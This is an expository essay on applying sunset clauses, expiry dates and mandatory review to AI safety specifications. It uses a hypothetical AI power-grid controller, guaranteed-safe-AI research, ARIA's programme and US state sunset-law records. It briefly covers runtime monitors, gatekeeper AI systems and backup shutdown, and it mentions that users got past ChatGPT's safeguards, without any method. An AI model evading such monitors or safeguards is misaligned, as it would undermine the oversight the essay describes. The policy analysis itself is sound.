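# Sunset clauses, expiry dates and mandatory periodic review for AI safety specifications

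## What does it mean for an AI safety specification to expire or face mandatory review?

A sunset clause ends a rule, power or permission on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. For example, the United States Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so each Congress has to vote again on whether to keep funding it. A mandatory review is milder because it only requires someone to re-examine a rule by a set date, and the rule stays in force whatever the review finds. Lawmakers use either one when they doubt that a rule will still suit conditions five or ten years later.

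Both devices could also apply to AI safety specifications. A safety specification is a precise, ideally mathematical, statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable. If several parties have to agree on one, such as governments or a regulator and the companies it oversees, each will want to know how long it binds them and what happens if they cannot agree again. The consequences of an expiry date depend largely on what it applies to, which is easiest to see in the research that treats specifications most formally.

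### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches it calls "guaranteed safe AI". It argues that when developers test a model and ask people to attack it, a clean result may only mean that nobody found the fault. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Where an AI system is as critical to safety as an aircraft or a nuclear plant, the paper says its developer should supply a quantitative guarantee.

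In a hypothetical example of such a guarantee, an AI controller balances a national electricity grid by deciding from minute to minute which power stations and batteries run. A regulator, the grid operator and several consumer groups have agreed that the chance of a large blackout may not exceed 1 in 100 in any year.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Here it would cover demand, weather, the failure rates of lines and power stations, and how the grid's frequency changes when a station drops out. The safety specification is the blackout limit, written in terms that the world model can express and with "large" defined. The verifier checks, with a proof or a probability bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

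In the formal version, a policy π is a function that takes everything the controller has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over its next action. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V either computes that number or estimates a range for it. The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) falls within a "permissible set".

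For the grid, ψ(π, m) could be the highest yearly probability of a large blackout under any distribution in m. The permissible set is then the interval from 0 to 0.01, and a controller passes if the verifier returns "between 0 and 0.007". The specification consists of both ψ and the permissible set, because a measure of blackout risk without a limit would not rule out any controller. The regulator, the operator and the consumer groups bargained mostly over the upper end of that interval.

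Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the specification should encode society's own criteria for risk, which people should ideally settle through collective deliberation. They also think the specification can help in practice when parties distrust one another. For example, a consumer group can read it and have the proof certificate checked independently, instead of taking the operator's word that the controller is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the verification that helped states ratify nuclear treaties.

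How close this is to working depends on the domain. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write safety specifications, for example to keep a drone inside a safe region, so specifying a blackout limit is currently feasible, while specifying "never give harmful advice" for a chatbot is not. Building the world model is harder than writing the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable models of an AI system's effects as a research direction and acknowledges that they "remain challenging to construct".

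### The grid agreement with a clause, a review and a trigger

Suppose the agreement takes effect on 1 January 2027. With a four-year sunset clause, the 1-in-100 limit ends on 31 December 2030 unless the regulator, the operator and the consumer groups renew it. They can keep the figure, tighten it or loosen it. If they are still negotiating when that day ends, the limit lapses.

If the specification had a mandatory review instead of a sunset clause, the same parties would have to re-examine the limit by the end of 2030. They would consider the blackouts and near misses since 2027, what the controller has cost and saved, and whether consumers still accept the risk. Even if they concluded that 1 in 100 is far too lax, that limit would remain until they agreed on another. It would also remain if they never held the review. A party that likes the present limit therefore loses nothing when a review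 fails, whereas under the sunset clause it could lose the limit.

A review trigger is an event, such as a capability gain or an incident, that starts a review before its scheduled date. In the grid agreement, the trigger might be a blackout that cuts power to more than half a million homes, or the replacement of the controller's neural network with a more capable one.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the AI system while it runs and disabling it if there are signs that the world model is inaccurate, which is close to a trigger in software. If lines on the grid began to fail twice as often as the world model allows, the monitor could hand control to a backup at once. It could not settle whether 1 in 100 is still the right limit. The people who agreed on that limit would have to review it, and they may need months, so an agreement would do well to have the same signal trigger both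 the handover and the review.

### Constraint, proof and permission

So far the date has applied to the blackout limit. It could instead apply to the proof that the controller meets the limit, or to the controller's permission to operate, and the outcome would be very different in each case.

When a constraint such as the limit expires, it no longer restricts the system. The permissible set, which ran from 0 to 0.01, now runs from 0 to 1, so every policy passes, including one that loads the lines to their maximum to save the operator money. The controller keeps running and may still have its proof that it meets the old limit, but that limit no longer binds anyone. The 1994 US federal ban on assault weapons ended this way in 2004, when Congress let it expire. Other rules can soften the effect. For example, the operator of a real grid would still answer to its licence and to the courts.

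When a permission expires, the system has to stop. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this, though they present it as a way to make guarantees more reliable and never call it a sunset clause. Under their proposal, a developer deploys the AI system for a limited period, and it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier passes it again by the end of that period. The two-year limit on army funding works the same way, because the money stops without a new vote.

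When an AI controller's permission to run a power grid expires, the operator can't switch it off without a replacement, because something must keep balancing supply and demand. Dalrymple and colleagues give the similar example of disabling a self-driving car's controller on the motorway. They therefore require a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. On the grid, this might be a simpler controller with human dispatchers, which would have its own blackout risk. If the operator has let its control room staff shrink during four quiet years, that risk could well be higher than the AI controller's, so the safety of letting a permission expire depends on the backup.

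Who benefits from deadlock also depends on what expires. If the constraint expires, the beneficiary is whoever wants to run the grid with more risk, probably the operator, who then has a reason to drag out the talks. If the permission expires, it is whoever wants the controller gone. Parties who write only "this agreement ends on 31 December 2030" have chosen between these outcomes, perhaps without noticing. Which default they should choose, meaning what applies if they have not agreed by the deadline, is a separate question.

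A mathematical proof does not go out of date, but the world model it relies on does. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, so that a safety record from earlier years no longer holds. They advise developers to assume that conditions will change, not least because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. A power grid also changes as households buy electric cars and heat pumps and as data centres connect to it, so a proof from 2027 applies only to the grid as it was that year.

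A calculation in their paper illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier has proved that a policy meets the specification over n steps in the model, the policy will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step an hour and an ε of one in a million, this bound is about 99.1 per cent over a year (8,760 steps) and about 95.7 per cent over five years. Even in the first year, the doubt about the model, at about 0.9 per cent, is nearly as large as the blackout risk that the parties agreed to accept.

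This is partly an argument for short terms, and Dalrymple and colleagues add that a shorter horizon makes verification less complex. But twenty consecutive three-month proofs that all rely on the same unexamined world model multiply out to the same 95.7 per cent. Renewing a proof helps only if engineers have first compared the model with what the grid actually did and corrected it.

Renewal need not mean starting from scratch. Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that grew out of Dalrymple's ideas. In the second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she warns that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. She puts more hope in neural certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that an AI system finds by training and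 whose existence implies that the desired property holds. Checking a certificate takes far less work than finding one. If this approach works, the grid's engineers might test the old certificate against the corrected world model and search for a new one only if the old one fails.

When a proof expires, the limit still binds the grid operator and the permission still stands, but the operator can no longer show that the controller complies. Expiry stops the controller only if the agreement makes the permission depend on a current proof, as in the finite deployments that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. This condition can also be built into the machine, since they count AI hardware with a provable time limit among the near-term possibilities.

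Each kind of renewal also involves different people. Engineers can renew a proof without reopening the agreement on acceptable risk, and a regulator may be able to extend a permission alone. Only renewing the constraint requires the regulator, the operator and the consumer groups to negotiate that agreement again.

### How far practice has come

ARIA has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The original aim was to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that monitor other AI systems and let them act only within verified limits, and to win wide agreement that powerful AI should run behind them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call for proposals set aside £3.4 million for the social side of this work: ways for stakeholders to deliberate over specifications and acceptable risk, and to bargain when they can't reconcile their differences. The programme chose six teams, including one led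 by Markus Brill on aggregating safety preferences and one led by Aviv Ovadya on deliberative specifications.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that AI capabilities had advanced faster than he expected, and that he now wanted a general toolkit for mathematical assurance instead of the earlier focus on controlling physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, which include grid controllers, and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. It still lists grid balancing as a possible domain for demonstrating its tools.

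Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely", and she has turned the programme towards making society more resilient. Her thesis still includes work on preferences, covering how diverse groups can settle on acceptable risks and how to aggregate their views into specifications, even when information about those views is partial. Funding may be more limited than this suggests, because ARIA (2024) scheduled the first grants to start in March 2025 and last at most 18 months, so they would end by about September 2026.

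*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy, Brill and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical study of which options a group should consent to, given what each member values and which options each finds acceptable. An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or because a clearly better option exists.

Under their rule for minorities, a coalition with a share s of the voters can block an option if none of its members accepts it and all of them prefer more than a share 1 − s of the options to it. If households that depend on medical equipment made up 30 per cent of the voters on the grid's blackout limit, they could block any limit that they all find unacceptable and all rank below more than 70 per cent of the alternatives. Dong and colleagues tested such rules on five datasets, on subjects from political elections to moral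 dilemmas. They mention energy grids only as a motivating case. Their model also does not include time, so it turns one set of attitudes into one set of acceptable options without specifying how long the consent lasts.

Actual specifications for advanced AI are quite different. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an emerging best practice in which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own model "specifications" or "constitutions". Each is written in ordinary language by a single party. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, and they place ordinary language interpreted by a black-box AI at 2.

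*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) observes that AI systems often ignore what stakeholders want or give them no way to say it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), even the prior step of judging whether a system's total risk is acceptable "remains underdeveloped".

None of these works reports a formal specification that several independent parties negotiated and that now governs a deployed AI system, though one may exist privately, for instance in an industrial contract. For now, evidence on expiry and review has to come from related cases: laws and treaties with end dates, the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves, and software permissions that expire on a set date.

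## Why force a reconsideration instead of amending when the need arises?

The parties to the grid agreement could give its 1-in-100 blackout limit no end date and amend it whenever one of them saw a reason to. That would save them a round of talks every four years and remove the risk of a lapse. People who favour expiry dates argue that a rule needs the consent of those who now live under it, that amendments are too easy to block, that evidence arrives after a rule is written, and that parties may accept a three-year rule that they would refuse if it were permanent.

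### Consent

*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, asks whether one generation has a right to bind the next. Jefferson was then the American minister in Paris, where the French were drafting a constitution, and he was preoccupied with public debt. He began from the claim that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use and profit from a property without owning it.

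His argument has four steps:

- The dead have no rights over the earth.
- A man therefore cannot, by natural right, commit his land to paying his debts after he dies. If he could, he might use up its yield for several generations to come.
- A society has no more rights than its members have between them.
- So a generation can bind itself but not its successors, and a law that people enforce after its makers have gone rests on force, not right.

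An heir may have to pay his father's debts, but only because the law of his society requires it. Jefferson saw no such law governing obligations between one generation and the next.

To turn this into years, he had to decide how long a generation lasts. If everyone were born on the same day and came of age at 21, the answer would be 34 years, the average time they would have left to live. But people come of age and die every day, so he calculated how long it would take for half the adults alive when a decision was made to die. He took a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which listed 23,994 deaths by age, and imagined a society with 23,994 births a year whose members lived to those ages. It would have 617,703 inhabitants, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law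 naturally expires after 19 years.

Jefferson anticipated the objection that the living can always repeal an old law. He replied that repeal would be equivalent to expiry only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without impediment, which no form of government achieves. The people cannot assemble, their representation is unequal, factions take over the public councils, and bribery corrupts the members. He concluded that a law of limited duration is "much more manageable than one which needs a ...".

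In his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison thought that a constitution in need of regular renewal would lose the respect that comes with age, breed factions, and risk an interregnum, a period with no valid government. He also thought that the living could owe debts incurred by the dead, because they inherit the improvements the dead made as well as the bare earth, and because a debt incurred to repel an invasion benefits people not yet born. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would expire with them unless legislators renewed the laws in time. Even the possibility of a lapse would lower the value of property, increasingly so as the expiry date approached.

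On consent itself, he replied that people who live under a law without objecting have tacitly assented to it. Without tacit assent, he argued, majority rule would also collapse, because nobody born into a society has expressly agreed to let the majority bind them. Every new adult would have to give that agreement, or everyone would have to pass every law again unanimously.

Tacit assent is a good answer only where people who object can do something about it, so Jefferson's point about repeal matters here too. Madison admitted that the doctrine could be dangerous, but he thought a well-planned government could remedy that danger more easily than the problems of constant expiry. He did not oppose all end dates. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, recounts that Madison successfully proposed one for a law on import duties in the First Congress.

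Jefferson's position had softened by 1816. He wrote to Samuel Kercheval that it was better to put up with moderate imperfections in a constitution than to make frequent and untried changes. He asked for an opportunity to revise the constitution every nineteen or twenty years, which is closer to a mandatory review than to a sunset clause.

Nineteen years is far too long for a rule about AI, but the population bound by a rule can turn over faster than it would through deaths alone. If a tenth of the households on the grid moved away each year and others replaced them, half of the original households would be gone in under seven years. But the newcomers chose to move there, so Madison's tacit assent applies better to them than to people born under a law. The consent argument probably supports an outer limit on how long the parties go without reconsidering the agreement, but it gives little reason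 for a term of three or four years.

### Obstruction

Jefferson's complaint about repeal does not depend on his views about the dead. To repeal a rule, someone has to raise the matter, find time for it and defeat whoever gains from the old terms. Gersen points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in whether they continue if the legislature does nothing, and that blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law. An expiry date moves the harder task from the rule's opponents to its supporters. Elbridge Gerry made this case in the First Congress, warning that without an end date the president or a single house could prevent a repeal.

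Expiry also puts the subject on the agenda. Gersen cites 1992 research that found expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs. An aide on one committee explained that a nuclear power law was about to expire, so it had become the committee's agenda whether or not the members wanted it.

Madison had already noticed the weakness in this. The obstacles that can prevent the repeal of an oppressive law can also prevent the renewal of a necessary one, which risks anarchy. Under a sunset clause, a minority that could have blocked a repeal can instead block a renewal, whether the rule is sound or obsolete.

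The outcome then depends on what the blocking party can fall back on. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal of laws and concludes that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators find the underlying permanent policy acceptable, rather than on the temporary policy itself. Suppose the grid operator's licence and the courts would hold the yearly chance of a large blackout to about 4 in 100 if the agreed limit lapsed. The operator offers to renew at 2 in 100. The consumer groups were content with the current 1 in 100 and had hoped for 1 in 200, but they sign because 2 in 100 is better than 4. Had the limit been permanent, they could have refused and kept 1 in 100, so an expiry date does not help everyone who is stuck with old terms.

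Lawmakers can also overcome obstruction while leaving the rule in force. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) describes devices that American lawmakers have developed to make policy easier to change, such as procedures that remove the threat of a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators hold up a bill. Gersen mentions a bill Senator Kennedy introduced in 1979 that would have scheduled reviews of groups of federal agencies, with the president sending recommendations to Congress. If the committees did nothing for a year, the recommendations would have gone straight to a floor vote in each house.

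The grid agreement could copy this. Every four years any party could propose an amendment, two of the three parties could adopt it, and the old limit would apply until they did. But each party would have to give up its veto in advance, and a government or company facing its rivals may well refuse. Congress never passed a general law on sunset review, either Kennedy's version or any other. If every party insists on a veto, an expiry date may be the only way to make a stubborn party negotiate, but it works only if that party fears the lapse.

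Repeated negotiation also takes effort, though Gersen doubts that temporary laws always take more effort in total. A temporary law has to pass at least twice to continue, but it is usually easier to pass the first time, and its supporters put less effort into defending it near the end of its term because opponents can wait for it to expire. Leaving aside the effort of defending it, suppose that a permanent agreement takes 100 days to negotiate, while a four-year one takes 70 days now and 80 days at renewal. If the parties discount future effort by 5 per cent a year, the temporary agreement takes the equivalent of about 135 days now. They would have to discount future effort by more than a fifth each year for the temporary agreement to take less effort than the permanent one.

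### Learning

Lawmakers who write a rule about a new technology know less than they will a few years later. Gersen argues that because later information is at least as good as what was available at the start, deciding twice is more likely to produce the right policy than deciding once. This holds for questions with a right answer, such as whether a controller can keep blackouts below 1 in 200 without great expense. But how much risk households ought to bear is partly a matter of preference, and more data may not bring the parties closer to agreement.

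Gersen adds two further benefits. First, people often overestimate a risk they have just noticed, and a temporary law lets politicians respond without committing themselves permanently. (People may also have underestimated the risk before, so doing nothing is not obviously wiser.) Second, when companies know more than the regulator and must return for renewal, lawmakers can punish them for having misled anyone the first time. He compares this with venture capital, where investors pay out money in stages and can stop if a startup disappoints them.

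Ranchordás (2015) applies similar reasoning to innovation. When regulators cannot make informed predictions about a new product, she recommends temporary rules that they test and review systematically. As an alternative, she suggests a sunrise clause, which sets a rule now but brings it into effect later. If a coming technology may be dangerous, the clause can specify safety measures in advance and give innovators time to adjust. *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* also warns against rushing into temporary rules. In some cases, such as driverless cars, regulators should wait until they know more or until the technology is in wide commercial use.

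Kysar (2011) argues that sunsets tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen himself concedes that legislators may ignore what they learn, and whether renewals are real decisions is an empirical question. He also points out that people behave differently under a rule they expect to end. A grid operator that expects the limit to disappear in 2030 might hire batteries for four years instead of building a new power line. Reviewers would then find that the limit had been expensive and had achieved little, and the parties might drop a rule that would have worked well if the operator had expected it to last.

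Gersen's own case study does not fit his theory well. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers asked the US government to share their losses from terrorism. They told Congress that terrorism was a unique risk and that private markets could readily insure natural disasters but not terrorism. But insurers had sought similar federal support for natural disasters in three earlier Congresses. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 ran for three years, so the insurers knew they would have to come back, but this apparently did not make them more candid. Congress did change the terms when it renewed the programme in 2005, by raising the thresholds for federal help, and it set another end date.

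Gersen suggests that temporary rules work better where the useful information comes from outside, for example from scientific research that continues during the term. This suits AI fairly well. Over four years, researchers may find better ways to test a controller, and accidents on other grids may expose faults that nobody had modelled, regardless of what this operator expects to happen in 2030. But the parties could use all of that in a mandatory review. Learning is a reason to review the limit on a set date, but it doesn't by itself show that the limit should end if the parties fail to agree.

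### Agreement

A short term can also make possible an agreement that would otherwise fail. Gersen considers a rule worth v a year to someone who gives next year δ times the weight of this year. If the rule is permanent, its total value is v + δv + δ²v + …, or v/(1 − δ). With a δ of 0.95, a permanent rule is worth 20v and a three-year rule about 2.85v, so a party that expects to lose from the rule has about a seventh as much at stake over three years.

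That is not enough for a deal, because those who expect to gain also get only a seventh. The term matters when a party does not know how the rule will affect it and can leave once it finds out. Suppose the grid operator sees a 60 per cent chance that the limit will earn it £1 million a year, through public trust and fewer claims for damages, and a 40 per cent chance that it will cost £4 million a year. Its expected loss is £1 million a year, or £20 million in today's terms if the limit is permanent, so it refuses a permanent limit.

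Under a three-year term the expected loss is only £2.85 million. If the limit then turns out well, the operator renews it permanently. Allowing for the 60 per cent chance of this, the prospect is worth about £10.3 million today. If the limit turns out badly, the operator does not renew it. The arrangement is worth about £7.4 million to the operator overall, so it signs. Gersen cites related work by Barbara Koremenos, whose model of negotiation shows how uncertainty can lead to agreements in stages.

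People may also misjudge a rule they have never lived under. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) proposes temporary law as a kind of nudge, a way to steer people with biased judgement while leaving them a choice. A grid operator that fears a blackout limit mainly because it is unfamiliar might stop objecting after working under one for three years.

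The same arithmetic supports the objection that short terms make strict rules cheap to promise and easy to abandon. The operator in the example drops the limit exactly when keeping it would cost money, which may well be when the limit restrains the operator most. Suppose instead that an operator is certain the limit will cost it £4 million a year. A permanent promise would cost £80 million and a three-year promise about £11.4 million. If signing wins it a contract worth £15 million, it will sign the three-year agreement with no intention of renewing.

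Gersen reports anecdotal evidence that temporary laws are harder to stop at the outset than permanent ones, and they are certainly easier to get rid of. But labeling a law temporary is a poor guide to how long it will last. Congress let the assault weapons ban lapse in 2004. The Patriot Act, which extended the government's surveillance powers, passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks with about half of its powers due to end in 2005. Congress renewed most of those in March 2006, after a three-month extension.

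A strict limit for three years is better than no limit at all, as defenders of short terms can reply, but it can be worse than a looser permanent limit. Suppose the operator would also have accepted a permanent limit of 2 in 100. Under that limit, the expected number of large blackouts over the decade is 0.20, compared with 0.31 for three years at 1 in 100 followed by seven years at 4 in 100. The consumer groups should ask what other limits the operator would have accepted before they welcome the stricter figure.

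They might hope that public opinion would make the limit hard to abandon. Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on army funding similarly in the *Federalist* essays of the 1780s, as Gersen recounts. He argued that legislators would have to vote on the army in front of their constituents, and that the opposition would warn the public. But army funding is a permission, whereas a constraint such as the blackout limit can lapse without a vote.

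### Why a safety constraint differs from an ordinary regulation

In 1992 the US Congress let a tax exclusion for legal services provided by employers expire. Some employees lost money, and a later Congress could have given it back. For many ordinary rules, a lapse is likewise a nuisance that lawmakers can mostly repair.

People make plans that depend on a safety constraint lasting much longer than one term. A hospital chooses its generators, and a family with a ventilator at home decides whether to buy a battery, assuming the grid will be about as reliable in 2035 as it is now. Madison's worry about property applies to them. As the expiry date approaches, the protection is worth less even if the parties renew it on the last day, and only those who follow the talks closely will know to prepare. An AI developer that expects a limit to lapse in December may also hold back a risky release until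 January.

Harm done during a gap may also be permanent. The argument from learning assumes that the next decision can correct the last one. This is roughly true when a limit is too strict, since it wastes money each year until the parties loosen it. But if the grid's limit lapsed for six months and the risk rose to 4 in 100 a year, the chance of a large blackout in that time would be about 2 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. Engineers could restore the power afterwards, but some patients who depended on it might already have died. Harm from advanced AI could be even harder to contain. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) while no limit applies, introducing a new limit won't remove the copies people already have.

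*The Innovation State* (2015) recommends experiments when regulators are unsure which rules are best, but not when their doubts concern "the risks to public health or safety". The parties to an AI safety specification will usually have both kinds of doubt. The arguments from consent and learning require only that the parties review the limit, which can stay in force while they do. The arguments from obstruction and agreement work only if there is a real prospect that the limit will end, so parties who rely on them have to weigh a possible bargain against a period of unpredictable length without the limit.

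## Do expiry dates bring real reconsideration or renewal by inertia?

Renewal by inertia means renewing a rule without any real examination of whether it should still stand. If the parties to the grid agreement expect to renew the blackout limit this way every four years, nobody has a reason to make concessions, and the end date only adds paperwork. The largest record of how often renewal by inertia happens comes from the American states, which have put end dates on hundreds of their own agencies and boards since 1976.

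### The state sunset laws

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. Under such a law, an agency or licensing board closes on a set date unless the state legislature votes to continue it, and auditors or legislative staff usually review it before the vote. Terms typically run from four to twelve years. Kearney's *Sunset* (1990), which reviews earlier research and reports a 1988–89 survey of the adopting states, counts 36 states that passed sunset laws between 1976 and 1982, of which 12 had since abandoned them.

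Daniels (1994), in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, reports Kearney's figures alongside an earlier count by Common Cause, the citizens' lobby whose model bill most of these states followed. Common Cause found in 1982 that the states had closed 271 agencies and boards, and Kearney counted 325 by January 1989. If the two counts are comparable, the states closed about 45 bodies a year in the first six years and about eight a year in the next seven.

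Inertia may explain that drop, but the first reviews may also have removed the boards that were easiest to do without, leaving fewer for later reviews to close. Kearney describes many of the closed bodies as nonfunctional or redundant. Some states had also stopped reviewing. Closing agencies did not necessarily shrink the government, since Florida closed 90 after 1978 and created 104 new ones.

The states that gave up sunset reviews complained that the reviews took too much time and money, that interest groups lobbied heavily, that few agencies closed and that few citizens took part. Kearney also compared these states with those that continued, and found that all the dropouts except Illinois had weak legislatures, with part-time members and little professional staff. Yet Daniels cites 1981 research which found that such legislatures were the most likely to adopt a sunset law, because they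 wanted help controlling the bureaucracy. The legislatures that most wanted reviews therefore often lacked the time and staff to carry them out. Alabama's legislature took on so many reviews at the start that it could not evaluate agencies seriously.

More states later dropped their sunset processes. Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports a 2001 survey in which 32 of the 45 states that replied had tried a sunset process and only 16 still had one. South Carolina ended its sunset programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than the state gained by closing programmes.

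Other counts are more favorable to sunset laws, partly because they use a looser definition. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* includes a state where agencies have not expired automatically since 1992. The legislature there has to pass a bill to close an agency, as in an ordinary repeal.

In *Sunset Legislation in the States*, a Mercatus Center study, Baugus and Bose (2015) collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states. They chose the states to represent the main types of sunset law, and the years covered differ by state.

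| State | Years | Reviews | Bodies or laws ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 |
| Texas | 2006–2013 | 79 | 14 |
| Maryland | 2007–2012 | 47 | 3 |
| Nevada | 2012 | 29 | 3 |
| Oklahoma | 2012 | 21 | 2 |
| Alaska | 2012–2014 | 17 | 0 |
| Connecticut | 2013–2014 | 12 | 0 |
| Delaware | 2014 | 10 | 0 |
| Arizona | 2007–2013 | 9 | 0 |
| Washington | 2007–2014 | 6 | 2 |
| Hawaii | 2010–2014 | 1 | 1 |

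Of the 505 reviews, 104 (21 per cent) ended in termination. But Ohio reviews far more small boards and temporary committees than the other states do, and without Ohio the rate is about 11 per cent.

Renewal could also mean substantial change. Baugus and Bose looked at 15 reports, a sample they call "nonscientific but suggestive". Seven of the boards or laws continued with significant changes or recommendations, five continued largely unchanged, two ended, and one decision was postponed. Even when a board ends, its functions may continue. Maryland closed its State Board of Electrologists, which licensed people who remove hair with electric needles, because the trade had too few licensees to pay for a board. The state kept the licences and gave the board's work to a committee under the nursing board.

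The evidence on whether sunset reviews save money is mixed. A Nevada study cited by Baugus and Bose estimated that Texas's reviews saved about $784 million over 27 years, or $27 for every dollar they cost. But Jonathan Waller found in a 2009 dissertation that states with sunset laws spent only slightly less per person than other states, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both findings may be right, because $29 million a year would be a tiny share of spending in a state as big as Texas.

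Sobel and Dove's *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* (2016) compared all fifty states and found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study he wrote with a colleague, which found that end dates on agencies brought the most consistent gains, though these varied a good deal between states. End dates on rules helped only where legislators really examined the rules and a rule lapsed unless they acted. Otherwise, he writes, the dates become "symbolic deadlines". Neither result shows how much thought went into the decisions, since the amount of regulation would also fall if officials forgot to renew rules.

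### How Texas does it

Texas has kept its sunset law since 1977 and publishes more about the results than most states. Its Sunset Advisory Commission has 12 members: five state senators, five state representatives and two members of the public. It employs its own staff and has 134 bodies on its schedule, of which it reviews about 22 every two years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) sets out the procedure, which for the current round runs as follows:

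1. In September 2025 the commission posted a self-evaluation from each agency under review. The agency describes its work, supplies performance data and names problems it sees in itself.
2. The commission's staff evaluate the agency, starting with whether Texas still needs it. They take confidential comments from the public and publish a report with recommendations.
3. The commission holds a public hearing on the report. At a second meeting it votes on which changes to recommend.
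4. Between January and June 2027 the legislature considers a bill for each agency. It can change the commission's recommendations, drop them or add its own.
5. If the bill passes, the agency usually continues for another 12 years. If no bill continues it, the agency is abolished, with up to a year to wind up its business.

State law lists 16 questions for the staff to ask about every agency. They include whether the agency duplicates another agency's work, whether it handles complaints promptly, whether a lighter form of regulation would protect the public equally well and, more recently, how it oversees any AI systems it uses.

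The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that Texas has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. The state has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and another 54 while transferring or merging their work. About 7 per cent of reviews have therefore ended in outright abolition, and 16 per cent in abolition of either kind. The rate for bodies at risk must be somewhat higher, because some of those reviewed are exempt from abolition.

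The commission also claims savings and revenue of $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for each dollar of its funding. The Nevada study gives a figure of $27 for a different period, which suggests that such estimates are rough. Since 2001, 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. That rate is better evidence of reconsideration than the abolitions are, but it comes from the commission itself, and its staff presumably know which proposals the legislature will accept.

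The 2025 outcomes give a better idea of how much the end date matters. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) covers 12 bodies, only three of which could be abolished. The legislature continued the prison department for 12 years. It also continued the Department of Information Resources but moved its cybersecurity work to a new state command.

The third was the Texas Lottery Commission. Reviewers found that its leaders had been passive in critical parts of the job, and the Sunset Commission ordered a second review of those leaders. After further missteps by the agency, the legislature let the agency's sunset bill fail, abolished the agency and moved the lottery to the state's licensing department. It also banned the courier services that buy tickets for customers, limited how many tickets a person can buy in one transaction, and ordered another review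 of the lottery for 2028–29. The lottery continued, but these changes make it hard to call that renewal by inertia.

The sunset bill for the Texas Ethics Commission failed in the same session. The other agency ended because its bill failed, but Texas law exempts the commission from abolition, so it continued without the bill's changes. Its next review is 12 years away.

Still, four river authorities that are also exempt from abolition went through the same round, and all their bills passed. Those bills cost the state nothing, so perhaps nobody opposed them. An end date seems to matter most when a change has opponents, which fits Jefferson's complaint about repeal.

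Texas has also missed its own deadlines. In 2009 the legislature adjourned without renewing several agencies, including the Department of Transportation, the largest in the state, and the governor had to call a special session. It is very unlikely that legislators had decided Texas no longer needed a transportation department.

### The threat behind a renewal

A low termination rate is a poor measure of the reviews if agencies change to avoid termination. Baugus and Bose concluded that sunset laws serve mostly to prompt such changes. They had expected to find that legislators used the deadlines to collect donations and favours from the trades whose boards were up for renewal.

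They looked for indirect signs of this, such as committees that were more partisan than the whole legislature or had party leaders as members. Of the 25 states with enough information, five had more partisan committees, four had party leaders on their committees, and only one had both. This is weak evidence either way, because they had no data on donations around the deadlines. They still think some of it goes on.

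In their preferred explanation, a legislature creates an agency for its own purposes, but the governor runs it, so over time the agency comes to follow the governor's preferences. Most state legislators are part-time and know much less about the agency than its managers do. They could cut its budget, but the agency often sits inside a large department, and a threat to defund the whole department is hard to believe. A sunset date lets them threaten one agency. Because the agency closes unless legislators act, its managers and supporters have to take account of what legislators want.

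The threat of expiry works only if legislators occasionally carry it out. Texas once let its dental board expire after the board failed to reach a compromise that the legislature favoured. Carl Parker, a Texas senator, said that legislators had little chance of getting answers from an agency unless it needed their votes. He thought that even the lowliest legislator could have some influence when a sunset date was approaching.

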